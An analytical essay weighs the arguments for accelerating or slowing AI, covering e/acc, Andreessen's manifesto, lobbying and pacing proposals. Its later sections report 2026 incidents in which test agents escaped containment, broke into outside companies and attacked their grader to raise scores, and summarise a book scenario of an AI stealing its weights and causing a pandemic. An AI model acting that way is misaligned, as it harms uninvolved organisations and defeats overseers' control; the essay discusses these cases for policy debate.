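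This is partly right. If a machine could suffer and hope as a person does, it would be arbitrary to ignore it because it ran on silicon. The *Notes* compare the opposite view to the old belief that the Earth is at the centre of the universe. But a new kind of mind could matter without being entitled to replace the minds that already exist. Parents expect their children to outlive them and disagree with them, but that does not entitle the children to hasten their parents' deaths.

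The *Notes* also argue that humans would never have existed if every earlier species had feared its evolutionary offshoots. That is probably true, and it was good for humans, but it did not benefit the species that died out, and in this analogy humanity is in their position.

The *Notes* tell readers not to worry that the successors might feel nothing, because unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be at a disadvantage against conscious ones. This is the document's most important claim for anyone tempted by its vision, but the *Notes* give almost no support for it. They posit that consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold. Chess programs have beaten every human player for years, presumably without feeling anything, so consciousness gives no decisive advantage on at least some tasks. If the claim is wrong, a civilisation could capture all the energy of its star with no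 conscious being left to enjoy it, and this would still be a great success by the *Notes*' measure of progress.

Verdon sounded milder in 2026. Hsu asked what he would say to someone who doesn't want humans to go away, however impressive the replacement. Verdon said he understood the wish, because evolution selects creatures that want their own genes and ideas to survive. But he said people should step outside that competition and look at it impartially. He expects every path to be taken, with some people editing their genes, others merging with machines, and some machines having no tie to humans. He said he was "at peace" with all of these outcomes and hoped that humans and AI would live in symbiosis.

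The appeal to evolution doesn't favour e/acc. If explaining how selection produced a preference takes away its authority, the preference for growth loses its authority too. Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had set out to engineer a "viral optimistic movement", which makes e/acc a clear example of an idea selected for spreading. An impartial observer would also have to count the wishes of the eight billion people who want to stay alive, rather than treat them as a bias to correct for.

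### Fisher's theorem and the value of variety

The case against regulation rests on a theorem from genetics by the statistician Ronald Fisher. As the *Notes* state it, a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. By this argument, rules that make companies more alike would slow improvement.

Fisher's theorem of 1930 is narrower. It equates the rate at which natural selection raises average fitness, by changing how common each gene is, with the additive genetic variance in fitness at that moment. Fitness here is success at leaving descendants, and additive variance is the part of the variance due to the separate average effects of genes. The theorem covers only the change that selection causes directly, with the environment and the genes' average effects held fixed.

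Those conditions leave out a lot. Selection favours tall trees because they shade their neighbours, but when every tree has grown taller, the forest gets no more light and the trees have put a great deal of wood into their trunks. Each increase in height raised fitness in Fisher's sense, but the worsening environment cancelled the gain. Competition between AI companies could easily work the same way.

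Two strains of bacteria in equal numbers, one growing at 1% an hour and the other at 3%, illustrate the theorem. Their average growth rate is 2% and the variance is one squared percentage point, so the average initially rises by 0.01 percentage points per hour as the faster strain takes over. If the slower strain instead shrinks by 5% an hour, the variance is sixteen times larger and the average initially rises sixteen times as fast. But the average starts at −1%, and it rises because the slower strain is dying off. In both cases improvement stops at 3%, when only the faster strain is left. The theorem doesn't explain where a better strain would come from, yet new inventions are the whole reason e/acc supporters want variety.

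It also assumes that the population survives the bad variants. Hsu suggested to Verdon that worried people would accept as much variety as possible if they could cut the risk of it going terribly wrong. Verdon replied that nobody can make that trade, because great inventions come from the same extremes as disasters. That is sometimes true, but living cells make that trade constantly. They spend energy on proofreading their DNA, which removes most copying errors, and evolution continues with the few that remain.

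Some regulation does reduce variety. A licence that only rich companies can afford will leave fewer companies. But competition law exists to stop one firm from taking over the rest, and countries with different rules are themselves an experiment. The *Notes* even praise the idea of many small states competing with different systems of government. Their stronger point is that central planners work from crude models and that information decays as it passes up a hierarchy. That is a good reason not to let an official choose the design of an AI system, but it does little to justify having no safety rules, since a city can require lightning rods without predicting where lightning will strike.

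### Trial and error without the physics

The most defensible version of e/acc treats the thermodynamics as a metaphor. Verdon has somewhat encouraged this reading. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that e/acc is a "very thin cultural framework" that others can adapt, and that calling thermodynamics the movement's god was playful, on the boundary between serious and not. The remaining argument is that nobody knows what AI will be good for or how it will go wrong, so many people experimenting independently will find out faster than a committee could, and if some of them are corrupt or foolish, the rest can carry on.

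This version avoids most of the objections above. It doesn't assume that the universe has a goal, and it gives ordinary human reasons to prefer an open system. It also fits what Verdon mostly talked about in 2026. He told Hsu that the greatest danger is a large gap in AI power, which would let one company or country dominate the others. His remedies are open-source models, freedom of speech for AI systems, and something like a right to bear arms for computing power, so that people can own the machines they rely on. He approved of the Trump administration's leaning towards deregulation. He rejected a pause because he expects America and China would both cheat.

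Trial and error works well when the errors are small enough to learn from and fall mainly on whoever made them. Software companies fail every day without killing anyone. People disagree about whether AI is like that, so neither the metaphor nor the physics can settle the dispute. Variety and speed are also separate benefits, and letting the few companies that build frontier models go faster would not obviously produce more variety. They mostly train similar language models on similar chips, and Verdon complains that the field neglects other kinds of computer, including his own.

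Verdon has also changed his view of central control. He said on Hsu's podcast that he used to want none but now thinks some balance is necessary. He argues that because so little information can reach a central authority, it should exert only a little control, as the American central bank does when it sets one interest rate and leaves the rest to companies. He would accept some regulation of AI in principle, but none of the current proposals, and for now he prefers none. Yet by Verdon's own standard, the waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for powerful new models is about as light as central control gets, because it sets a single number and leaves every design choice to the engineers.

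## The case for speed from markets, growth and lives saved

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), made the best-known case for faster AI that doesn't depend on believing the universe has a goal. He made it in two 2023 essays, *Why AI Will Save the World* (June) and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October).

The manifesto borrows Nick Land's picture of a "techno-capital machine", lists Beff Jezos and bayeslord among its "patron saints", and endorses accelerationism by name. But Andreessen reverses Land's main claim, that people are the machine's instruments, and insists that the machine "works for us", so his case depends on what AI does for people.

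### Growth and the record of past technology

Andreessen's argument from growth runs roughly as follows:

1. Growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology.
2. Rich countries are losing population, and the use of resources runs into physical and political limits.
3. Only technology can therefore keep growth going indefinitely.
4. Growth pays for almost everything else that people value, including basic research and welfare programmes.
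5. AI adds to intelligence, which every other invention depends on.
6. People should therefore build AI as fast as they can.

Most economists would accept something like the first four steps, though Andreessen exaggerates the historical gains. He credits intelligence with raising living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. A person on the edge of subsistence lives on a dollar or two a day, and 10,000 times that is several million dollars a year. The real average gain is probably closer to thirtyfold, which is still enormous.

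He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their inventions create. Everyone else gets the rest, largely through lower prices. If this held for AI, a company that earned $10 billion from a model would have created $490 billion of benefit for other people. This is a good reason to think markets develop technology too slowly, since investors ignore benefits they can't collect.

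Workers might not share in these gains. Andreessen relies on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is worse at everything still has work worth paying for, because the better worker's time is limited. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him because typing would take time away from surgery. AI weakens this argument because companies can run more copies of a program. If they can run as many as they like, and each does an hour's worth of bookkeeping for fifty cents, no employer will pay a human much more than that for the same work.

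Andreessen replies that prices would then fall almost to zero and new industries would emerge to meet new demand. Falling prices would help anyone with an income. But he also rejects a universal basic income, because he says it would turn people into "zoo animals", so his argument depends on wages holding up.

The last step of the argument relies on history. Andreessen points out that electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet all set off panics, and he thinks the benefits of most new technologies far outweigh the harms. Those inventions did very little until somebody used them, so their history is a guide to AI only if the same is true of AI. Andreessen says it is, describing AI as mathematics and code that people own and control. He argues that it has no goals because it is not alive, and that it won't come alive any more than a toaster will.

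A machine doesn't have to be alive to do damage nobody asked for. An autopilot has no desires, but it can fly a plane into a hillside if its instruments show the wrong altitude. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they coordinated through a software repository that their test environments shared. Andreessen had asked people who feared AI for a testable hypothesis. His own claim that people control AI is also testable, and the July attack is evidence against it.

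The writer Alan Jacobs, in margin notes on Andreessen's essay, caught an inconsistency on the same point. Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor with infinite patience and compassion, so AI has human virtues when he describes its benefits but is only code when he discusses its dangers. (Jacobs is no doomer. He sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone.)

The historical record is also biased, because nobody can look back on a technology that wiped out humanity. A long run of inventions that people survived is therefore weaker evidence about the next one than it seems. AI also doesn't fit the usual pattern of a panic. The New Atlantis, in an article sympathetic to accelerationists, notes that technologists have normally promoted their inventions while other people worried, whereas many of those worried about AI are building it. Andreessen explains this by citing the mathematician John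 von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer's regrets over the atom bomb, that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. That may be true of some AI researchers, but their worries could still be justified.

Even if AI proved as safe as radio, step six would need more support. A technology's benefits depend on how widely people use it as well as how good its newest version is. A limit on training new frontier models would leave everyone free to find uses for the existing ones.

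### Dispersed knowledge and harm to third parties

Andreessen shares e/acc's distrust of central planners. His reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices pass on scattered knowledge that no central office could collect. When a tin mine closes, for example, tin becomes more expensive, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why.

The argument is convincing about how to find good uses for AI. A planner is unlikely to guess that a plumber wants a chatbot to turn his voice notes into invoices, but the plumber knows what he wants and will pay for it.

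However, a price reflects only what buyers and sellers care about. When OpenAI tested its agents, Hugging Face was not a party to the test, so OpenAI faced no price that reflected the risk to Hugging Face. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Citation Needed accuses accelerationists of longing for a time before people noticed such costs, and gives climate change and online radicalisation as examples.

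Just as a company keeps only part of the benefits it creates, which is Nordhaus's point, it may bear only part of the harm it causes. Suppose a company worth $100 billion can release a model that will bring the world $100 billion in benefits, of which the company keeps 2%, or $2 billion. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the model will cause $20 trillion in damage. The world's expected loss is $200 billion, twice the benefit, so the release is a bad idea. But the company can't lose more than it is worth. Its expected loss is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, so it expects to come out ahead. These numbers are invented, but a company's interests can differ from the world's in this way whenever the possible damage is greater than the company could pay.

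Andreessen wrote in 2023 that he knew of no proposed bad use of AI that wasn't already illegal. He argued that governments should prosecute the criminals and use AI for defence, for example by building systems that verify real videos with cryptographic signatures. This is a reasonable way to deal with a person who misuses AI, but it works less well when no person intended the crime, as in July, or when the damage is too large to repair.

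Hayek left room for safety rules. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he accepted that a state could ban poisonous substances or require precautions in their use, and he recognised that prices don't account for the harm done by factory smoke. Andreessen's plan doesn't rely on markets alone either, since he wants governments to work with companies on defence and to use their full power to make Western AI dominant over China's. If officials know enough to direct that effort, they may also know enough to require a safety test.

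### Deaths from delay

Andreessen lists car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war among the causes of death that AI could reduce. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls the deaths that a missing AI would have prevented "a form of murder". Written out in full, the argument is:

1. AI will prevent many deaths.
2. If people slow AI down, it will begin preventing those deaths later.
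3. Some people will die in the meantime whom faster AI would have saved.
4. Holding back something that would save a life is morally the same as killing.
5. Slowing AI down is therefore a form of murder.

Fortune (2023) responded by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. It also asked about the lives that AI might end. The first question bears on step two, because a limit on frontier models need not affect a program that reads X-rays. But frontier models and medical research can't be separated completely, because researchers also use general models, and delaying those could delay a drug.

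The fourth step is much too strong. If failing to hasten a cure were murder, a biologist who took a month off would be a murderer, and so would an investor who funded a video game instead of a vaccine. As Citation Needed points out, Andreessen's own firm invested heavily in cryptocurrency, with money that could have gone to medical AI. People can reasonably think he should have spent it better without thinking he killed anyone.

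An accelerationist could answer that a law stopping a company from finishing a useful system is more like holding back a lifeguard who is about to jump in than like taking a holiday. Whoever restrains the lifeguard bears a responsibility for the drowning that a sunbather on the beach does not. This is a better argument than Andreessen's, but it applies less clearly to a company that delays its own model, since such a company does not stop anyone else from helping.

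But holding back a lifeguard is sometimes right, such as when his boat might run over other swimmers. Drug regulators act on this principle. Some patients die while a good drug is still in trials, but few people call the regulator a murderer, because trials also catch drugs that would have killed people. In the early 1960s American regulators refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. In countries that had allowed it, women who took it while pregnant gave birth to thousands of children with malformed limbs.

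Andreessen is still right on the important point that waiting can do harm, though people often treat it as the safe choice. His example is nuclear power. He thinks it would have replaced other fuels if not for the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back a new technology until they have good evidence that it is safe. Coal smoke has killed far more people than reactors have, so in that case caution probably did lead to more deaths.

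So anyone who wants to delay AI owes a justification to the people who would die waiting. The same duty applies to anyone who wants to hurry, because haste might also kill people. If step four were true, a company that skipped a safety test with fatal results would also be a murderer. Whether a given delay is justified depends on how many deaths it would prevent and how many it would cause.

### Who gains from caution

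Andreessen also argues that calls for caution serve the companies already in the lead. He draws on an old story from economics, in which American Baptists in the 1920s supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers profited because the ban removed their legal competitors. In AI, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear a disaster, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if rules kept rivals out. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which politicians presented as a cure for banks that were "too big to fail", though those banks are now much larger.

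Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Fixed costs are one way this happens. Suppose safety tests and paperwork cost every AI company $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a start-up with $20 million in the bank would have to close.

Amodei's call for pacing in September 2026 revived the charge. JD Vance, the US vice-president, said AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them" (TechRadar, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*). PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) repeated Andreessen's story that Biden administration officials had told him not to fund AI start-ups, because two or three big companies would run the industry under government control. His account is one investor's paraphrase of private meetings,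 repeated in a strongly partisan outlet.

The American Conservative makes a more detailed case, reporting that METR, which investigated the July attack, gets part of its money from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, who is Amodei's sister. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. These ties are a good reason to want evaluators whom the company neither chooses nor pays, though they don't show that anyone has skewed a result.

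The big companies were divided over regulation in 2025 and 2026, which suggests that they did not all want it as a shield. Sam Altman of OpenAI had told the Senate in 2023 that his company wanted to work with the government, but from August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the main campaign against state AI laws. In September 2026 Altman backed Amodei's call, and Brockman withdrew a promised $25 million from that campaign, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

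Anthropic fits the theory better, since it has consistently asked for rules. But in 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener that places its heaviest duties only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A company trying to crush start-ups would be unlikely to support a law that spares them. Pacing is more suspicious than SB 53, because a limit on the whole frontier would help whoever is ahead keep its lead, and in September 2026 that was arguably Anthropic.

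Motives also can't settle whether a rule is good, and Andreessen concedes that the arguments must be considered on their merits. Both sides have bootleggers, if the term means people who profit from the policies they support. As Jacobs noted, Andreessen's own motives are open to the same question, because he invests in AI companies and grows richer as they succeed.

### How the argument entered politics

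Andreessen wrote his first essay with politicians in mind. He told a podcast that a "hysterical freakout" over AI had arrived in Washington, as Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*. He later moved his support to Donald Trump's campaign, partly for reasons other than AI. The encyclopedia article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* cites a New York Times report that President Biden's proposed tax on billionaires prompted the switch.

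In August 2025 his firm, Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates). It aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). The network copied a cryptocurrency group that had used a large fund against unfriendly candidates of both parties. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future raised $125 million in its first months. One arm supported Democrats and another supported Republicans, while a nonprofit ran advertisements without having to name its donors. Anthropic helped fund a rival network, Public First, which wanted stricter rules.

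The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him in the Democratic primary, and a committee that Anthropic backed spent about $15 million for him. He lost 35% to 39%, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The side that spent nearly twice as much lost, so the result doesn't show that money decided the race.

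In September 2026, Amodei asked for a slowdown and Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This argument is about rivalry with other countries, chiefly China, and would apply even if AI did nothing for growth or health. Andreessen also makes it, and calls a Chinese victory the greatest risk.

Voters were less enthusiastic. In a CNBC survey reported by UA.News, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI development until Congress passes rules, and 32% wanted them to continue. The AI committees spent much less as the November midterms approached. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, tracked the two largest networks and found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

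Both networks then claimed success. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* counts 41 winners among the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, with two races still undecided, and 10 among Public First's 17. Many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats, so its figure is less impressive than it looks. It also spent over $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in heavily Republican South Carolina. Public First's winners included Wiener. Republicans did badly across the country, so one can't tell how many of these results had anything to do with AI. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good.

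### Supporters of speed and opponents of a rule

Many people vote with the accelerationists for reasons other than speed itself. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* explains that one of the main disputes between the campaign groups Leading the Future and Public First is whether Congress should pass a single set of AI rules that overrides state laws. A company might prefer one national rule because fifty different ones are expensive to follow, and that rule could be stricter than any state's. Leading the Future wants a light one, so it leans towards speed. Public First doesn't oppose AI, and NDTV Profit describes both networks as "unabashed promoters" of it.

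The two groups differ in what rules they would accept instead. Andreessen would accept very few. He wants large companies and start-ups to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can", and no regulatory barriers for open-source models, whose weights anyone can download. The PJ Media columnist is angry about a government takeover, but accepts that AI is dangerous and that some regulation may be necessary, and objects to who would be in charge of it.

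In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is as suspicious of Amodei as any accelerationist. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and that it is preparing to sell shares to the public. Yet he thinks an unregulated race between a few companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes. He objects to letting the industry police itself, and sees the companies' self-interest as a reason for someone else to regulate them.

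## The case for slowing AI down

Anyone who wants a government to regulate how fast AI develops, as Karpf does, has to explain what is wrong with the speed the companies have chosen. The main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems far more capable than people may escape human control, with catastrophic results.
2. Learning to control such systems takes time, and extra money cannot replace that time.
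3. AI is becoming more capable faster than people are learning to control it.
4. Developers, researchers and governments would use a delay to close this gap.
5. A delay would therefore lower the risk.

This conclusion leaves open how long a delay should last and whether its benefits would outweigh its harms. It also assumes that rivals would slow down too, and that unused chips and methods wouldn't cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterwards. Someone can accept the first three premises and still see no point in a delay, which was roughly Amodei's view in 2023.

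### Systems that escape control

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend an extreme version of the first premise. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. Kraus reviews their reasoning in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025).

Engineers grow a model rather than design it, and nobody can tell from its weights what it will do. Training a model to succeed at difficult tasks also trains it to behave as if it wants things, much as a chess program behaves as if it wants to protect its queen. Yudkowsky and Soares think these wants may be nothing like what the engineers intended. They compare this to evolution, which favoured people who survived and had children but produced people who crave ice cream and crisps. A superintelligence with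 such unpredictable goals would have little use for humans and, in their view, would easily win a conflict with them. They conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die.

Kraus thinks they haven't proved this. Nobody supervised evolution, whereas engineers can stop a training run, test the model and change course. Intelligence is also not the same as power. In a story in the book, an AI called Sable steals its own weights and starts a pandemic, and Kraus points out that better security at the company and at biological laboratories might have stopped it. But the first premise requires only a possibility, and Kraus himself says that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

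The essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) rejects the premise more thoroughly. It treats AI as a tool, like electricity or the internet, that people can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs, and it dismisses the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent.

Both sides could cite the incidents of 2026. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had escaped from a locked environment during a hacking test. They also broke into at least one other company, Modal Labs, to score higher on the test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) lists similar disclosures from Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic's Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations during tests, and one of Meta's models hacked another company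 after a mistake in setting up a test gave it internet access.

People who fear AI say they predicted that systems would pursue high scores in ways nobody wanted, as these did. A sceptic can reply that these were hacking tests, so the models did roughly what they were supposed to do, but to the wrong targets. On this view, the companies need better containment rather than slower progress.

The sceptic's reading fits the Meta case, where somebody had effectively left access open. It fits the OpenAI case less well, because those agents got past a barrier meant to contain them and attacked the program grading them. Still, none of these systems was superintelligent, and the damage was small. The incidents show that developers can't reliably keep today's agents to their task. That makes it more plausible that they would fail to do so with a far more capable system, but it doesn't establish how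 likely such a failure is or whether anyone would survive it.

### Time, money and help from AI

Some things take time to learn, however much money people spend. If a drug damages the liver only after five years, a company can't find this out in one year by enrolling five times as many patients. AI safety may have a similar problem. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), the blogger thezvi quotes Xerxes, a Google DeepMind researcher, who says that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet "whether it will keep behaving well when it matters".

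In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) wrote that a mature understanding of AI's risks could easily take decades, even with heavy investment. He suggested that companies adopt rough safety practices early, notice what goes wrong and revise them, as they do with their products. This would be quicker than waiting for the research to mature, but it still takes time because each round depends on the one before. Suppose it takes three months to find a fault, fix it and check the fix. A company that releases a new model once a year can complete four rounds on each model, but a company that releases one every two months can't complete a single round before the next model is out. More staff could work on several faults at once, but they couldn't start the second round before seeing the results of the first.

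The most serious objection to the second premise is that AI could do the safety research. If it could, a company could make up for a lack of time by buying more chips. Kraus calls this perhaps the most important reason for optimism. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AI may help people see problems without helping to fix them, and that a system clever enough to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust. They also claim that humans can't tell a correct solution from a wrong one, which Kraus finds rather bold. He thinks AI systems might soon be able to come up with useful ideas about alignment while still being safe to use.

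So far, AI seems to help with some parts of the work and not others. Models failed to design useful tests for METR, which suggests that they are still weak at deciding what to investigate. But thezvi quotes a commenter named Nick who says that agents have greatly sped up the best alignment researchers he knows.

Nick takes this as a reason to slow down. He used to think a delay was pointless, but now believes an extra six months might decide how things turn out. His reasoning is sound but incomplete. If AI doubles what researchers get done in a month, each month of delay allows twice as much research. But AI also speeds up work on making models more capable, so its help doesn't close the gap by itself.

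Alignment may also be easier than the pessimists fear. Amodei believes that with the right choices developers can make the risks of AI "very small", and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi, 2026) complains that he explains neither why he believes this nor how he would find out if he were wrong. If he is right, a delay would have downsides and achieve little. But nobody knows yet whether he is right, and finding out requires the research that a delay would allow.

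### Measuring the gap

AI is quickly becoming more capable. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could manage tasks that took a person about an hour and a half, and that Claude Opus 4.6 could manage 12-hour tasks a year later. The company expected tasks lasting days to be within reach in 2026 and tasks lasting weeks in 2027. METR's finding in November that the best models can do about a week's work suggests that this forecast is on track.

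The third premise compares two speeds, but researchers have no comparable measure of one of them, which is how fast people are learning to control AI.

The number of incidents is a poor measure of how safe AI agents are. If companies run ten times as many agents and each is half as likely to misbehave, there will be five times as many incidents even though each agent is safer. A better argument for slowing down is that each failure now does more harm. The chatbots of 2023 could not have organised an attack like the one in July, however badly their makers had trained them. So the risk can grow even as failures become rarer. Micah Carroll, a researcher at OpenAI, expects new models every couple of weeks that significantly raise the stakes of misuse and misalignment, and worries that safety work won't keep up.

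People on both sides also cite the companies' own safety reports. thezvi says the risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, and some of Google's, often contain embarrassing or alarming facts. A company has a strong reason not to invent its own security failures, so such admissions are fairly good evidence. Its reassurances are weaker evidence because it profits if people believe them. thezvi adds that Anthropic has written one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps another that it takes more seriously, which suggests legal reporting duties won't always produce the most informative documents.

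*AI as Normal Technology* argues for calm mainly on the grounds that companies and governments take decades to adopt new technology, which gives society time to adjust regardless of what happens in the lab. This is plausible for most of AI's economic effects. It is less reassuring about loss of control, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had adopted them.

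The gap would probably widen if AI took over AI research. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in the summer of 2026. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* (2026), Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, identify three unstated claims in the letter: the companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would be very risky, and an option to slow it down would be a good way to deal with the risk. Fist and Khan take these claims seriously but aren't sure of them. They recommend preparations that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated. They also think that with enough preparation, people might manage automated research safely and still have faster progress than today.

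That is a reasonable response to a premise that may become true before anyone can measure it. It is a stronger argument for preparing to slow down than for slowing down now.

### Whether people would use the time well

The fourth premise persuaded Amodei to change sides. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises the uses he now sees for a delay: running the companies more carefully, aligning models with human values, testing them for longer, and interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model.

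All of this work needs models worth studying, and some people think it always needs the newest ones. If they are right, stopping just before the next model would leave researchers without the one they need. Amodei raised this objection to a pause in 2023, but he thinks it no longer holds given the models of 2026. Researchers could spend years studying the models they already have.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the results wouldn't carry over to superintelligence. They argue that any AI people can safely test is too weak to kill everyone, so a method that works on it may fail on the first one that is strong enough. They compare this to sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth. Kraus replies that they don't explain why there should be such a sharp divide between the AIs people can test and the ones that could kill everyone, and that if each generation is only somewhat more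 capable than the last, researchers can adjust their methods as they go.

This disagreement affects what kind of delay makes sense. If methods carry over from one generation of models to the next, an extra year or two of research could help a great deal, as Amodei hopes. If they don't, more research on today's models would help much less, and the argument supports a prohibition that lasts until scientists understand such minds far better. So people who are very pessimistic about AI have less reason than Amodei to want a short pause, unless it is a step towards a longer one.

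Companies could also waste a pause. A six-month ban on new training runs wouldn't make anyone do safety research, and engineers could spend the time planning a bigger run. One remedy is to let a company go ahead only when its safety work meets a set standard, which is part of what Amodei now proposes. But this rule needs reliable tests. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can yet tell how dangerous a model will be, so companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes them, along with Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who thinks Amodei's waiting periods are too short to stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically.

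In an early trial of these ideas, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. thezvi reports that the evaluators have not received all of that access, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. A delay could still be useful, since the evaluators are still there and can still find problems. But advocates of a delay should ask for rules about how companies must use it, rather than rely on the companies' good intentions.

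### Jobs, consent and slow institutions

Some reasons for slowing AI down would apply even if AI could never kill anyone. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked whether people should automate away all jobs, including the fulfilling ones. That question is about where AI should lead, but how fast it develops also matters to workers.

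Suppose people in some occupation work for forty years, so that one in forty retires each year, and AI makes half of their jobs unnecessary. If this takes twenty years, employers can cut all of those jobs by not replacing people who retire. If the same technology does it in two years, retirement accounts for only a tenth of the cuts and 45% of the workforce must find other work, though the eventual saving is the same.

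This is a good argument for adopting AI gradually, but a limit on frontier models would help only partly, because employers could still replace people with existing models. Governments could also help displaced workers more directly by paying for retraining or by taxing what employers save through automation, and those measures wouldn't delay medical discoveries.

The argument from consent is that a few companies shouldn't make decisions this big for everyone else. The 2023 letter's supporters objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". Some people inside the companies agree. When he signed the 2026 letter, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that democratic processes should decide the pace of progress, and that voters need far more information before they can decide it.

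The argument from consent supports giving the public time to decide, whatever it then decides. An accelerationist could point out that Americans elected a president who favours speed. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. This is a fair point, because anyone who appeals to democracy has to accept that voters might choose to go fast. But people vote for a president for many reasons, and in the CNBC survey about half of American voters preferred a pause until Congress passes rules. More importantly, people in Kenya or Brazil would share the danger and had no vote in that election.

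Institutions also need time to write rules and learn how to apply them. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes all day to say hello. The European Commission, for example, proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, but the law did not enter into force until August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in between, in November 2022, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models to the original draft.

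Legislators may not use the extra time, since they often wait for a disaster before acting, but some have already acted. In September 2026, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI wrote a letter urging the companies to slow down together until safety had caught up (New York State Assembly, 2026). Although they had just passed these laws, they did not think the laws were enough, and they believed coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

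### What the supporters of a slowdown have asked for

People who accept some version of these arguments want very different things. The table runs roughly from the mildest request to the strictest.

| Proposal | What its supporters want | When the restraint would end |
|---|---|---|
| Grace's essay (2022) | Serious thought about slowing AI, by any of a dozen ordinary means | Depends on the means |
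| "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026) | American support for international work on tools for slowing the frontier | It would not yet begin |
| Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026) | Evaluators inside companies, then agreed speed limits among democracies, then worldwide | When safety has kept up |
| Future of Life Institute's pause letter (2023) | No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
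| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | A prohibition on developing superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's book (2025) | A treaty to monitor most advanced AI chips and shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence | No date |

Grace was writing for people who already feared AI. Her main complaint was that they held two ways of preventing disaster to different standards. They spent years trying to design a safe machine that could take over the world, despite the difficulty, but dismissed slowing AI down because it would mean coordinating a lot of people. She didn't think coordinating people was obviously harder.

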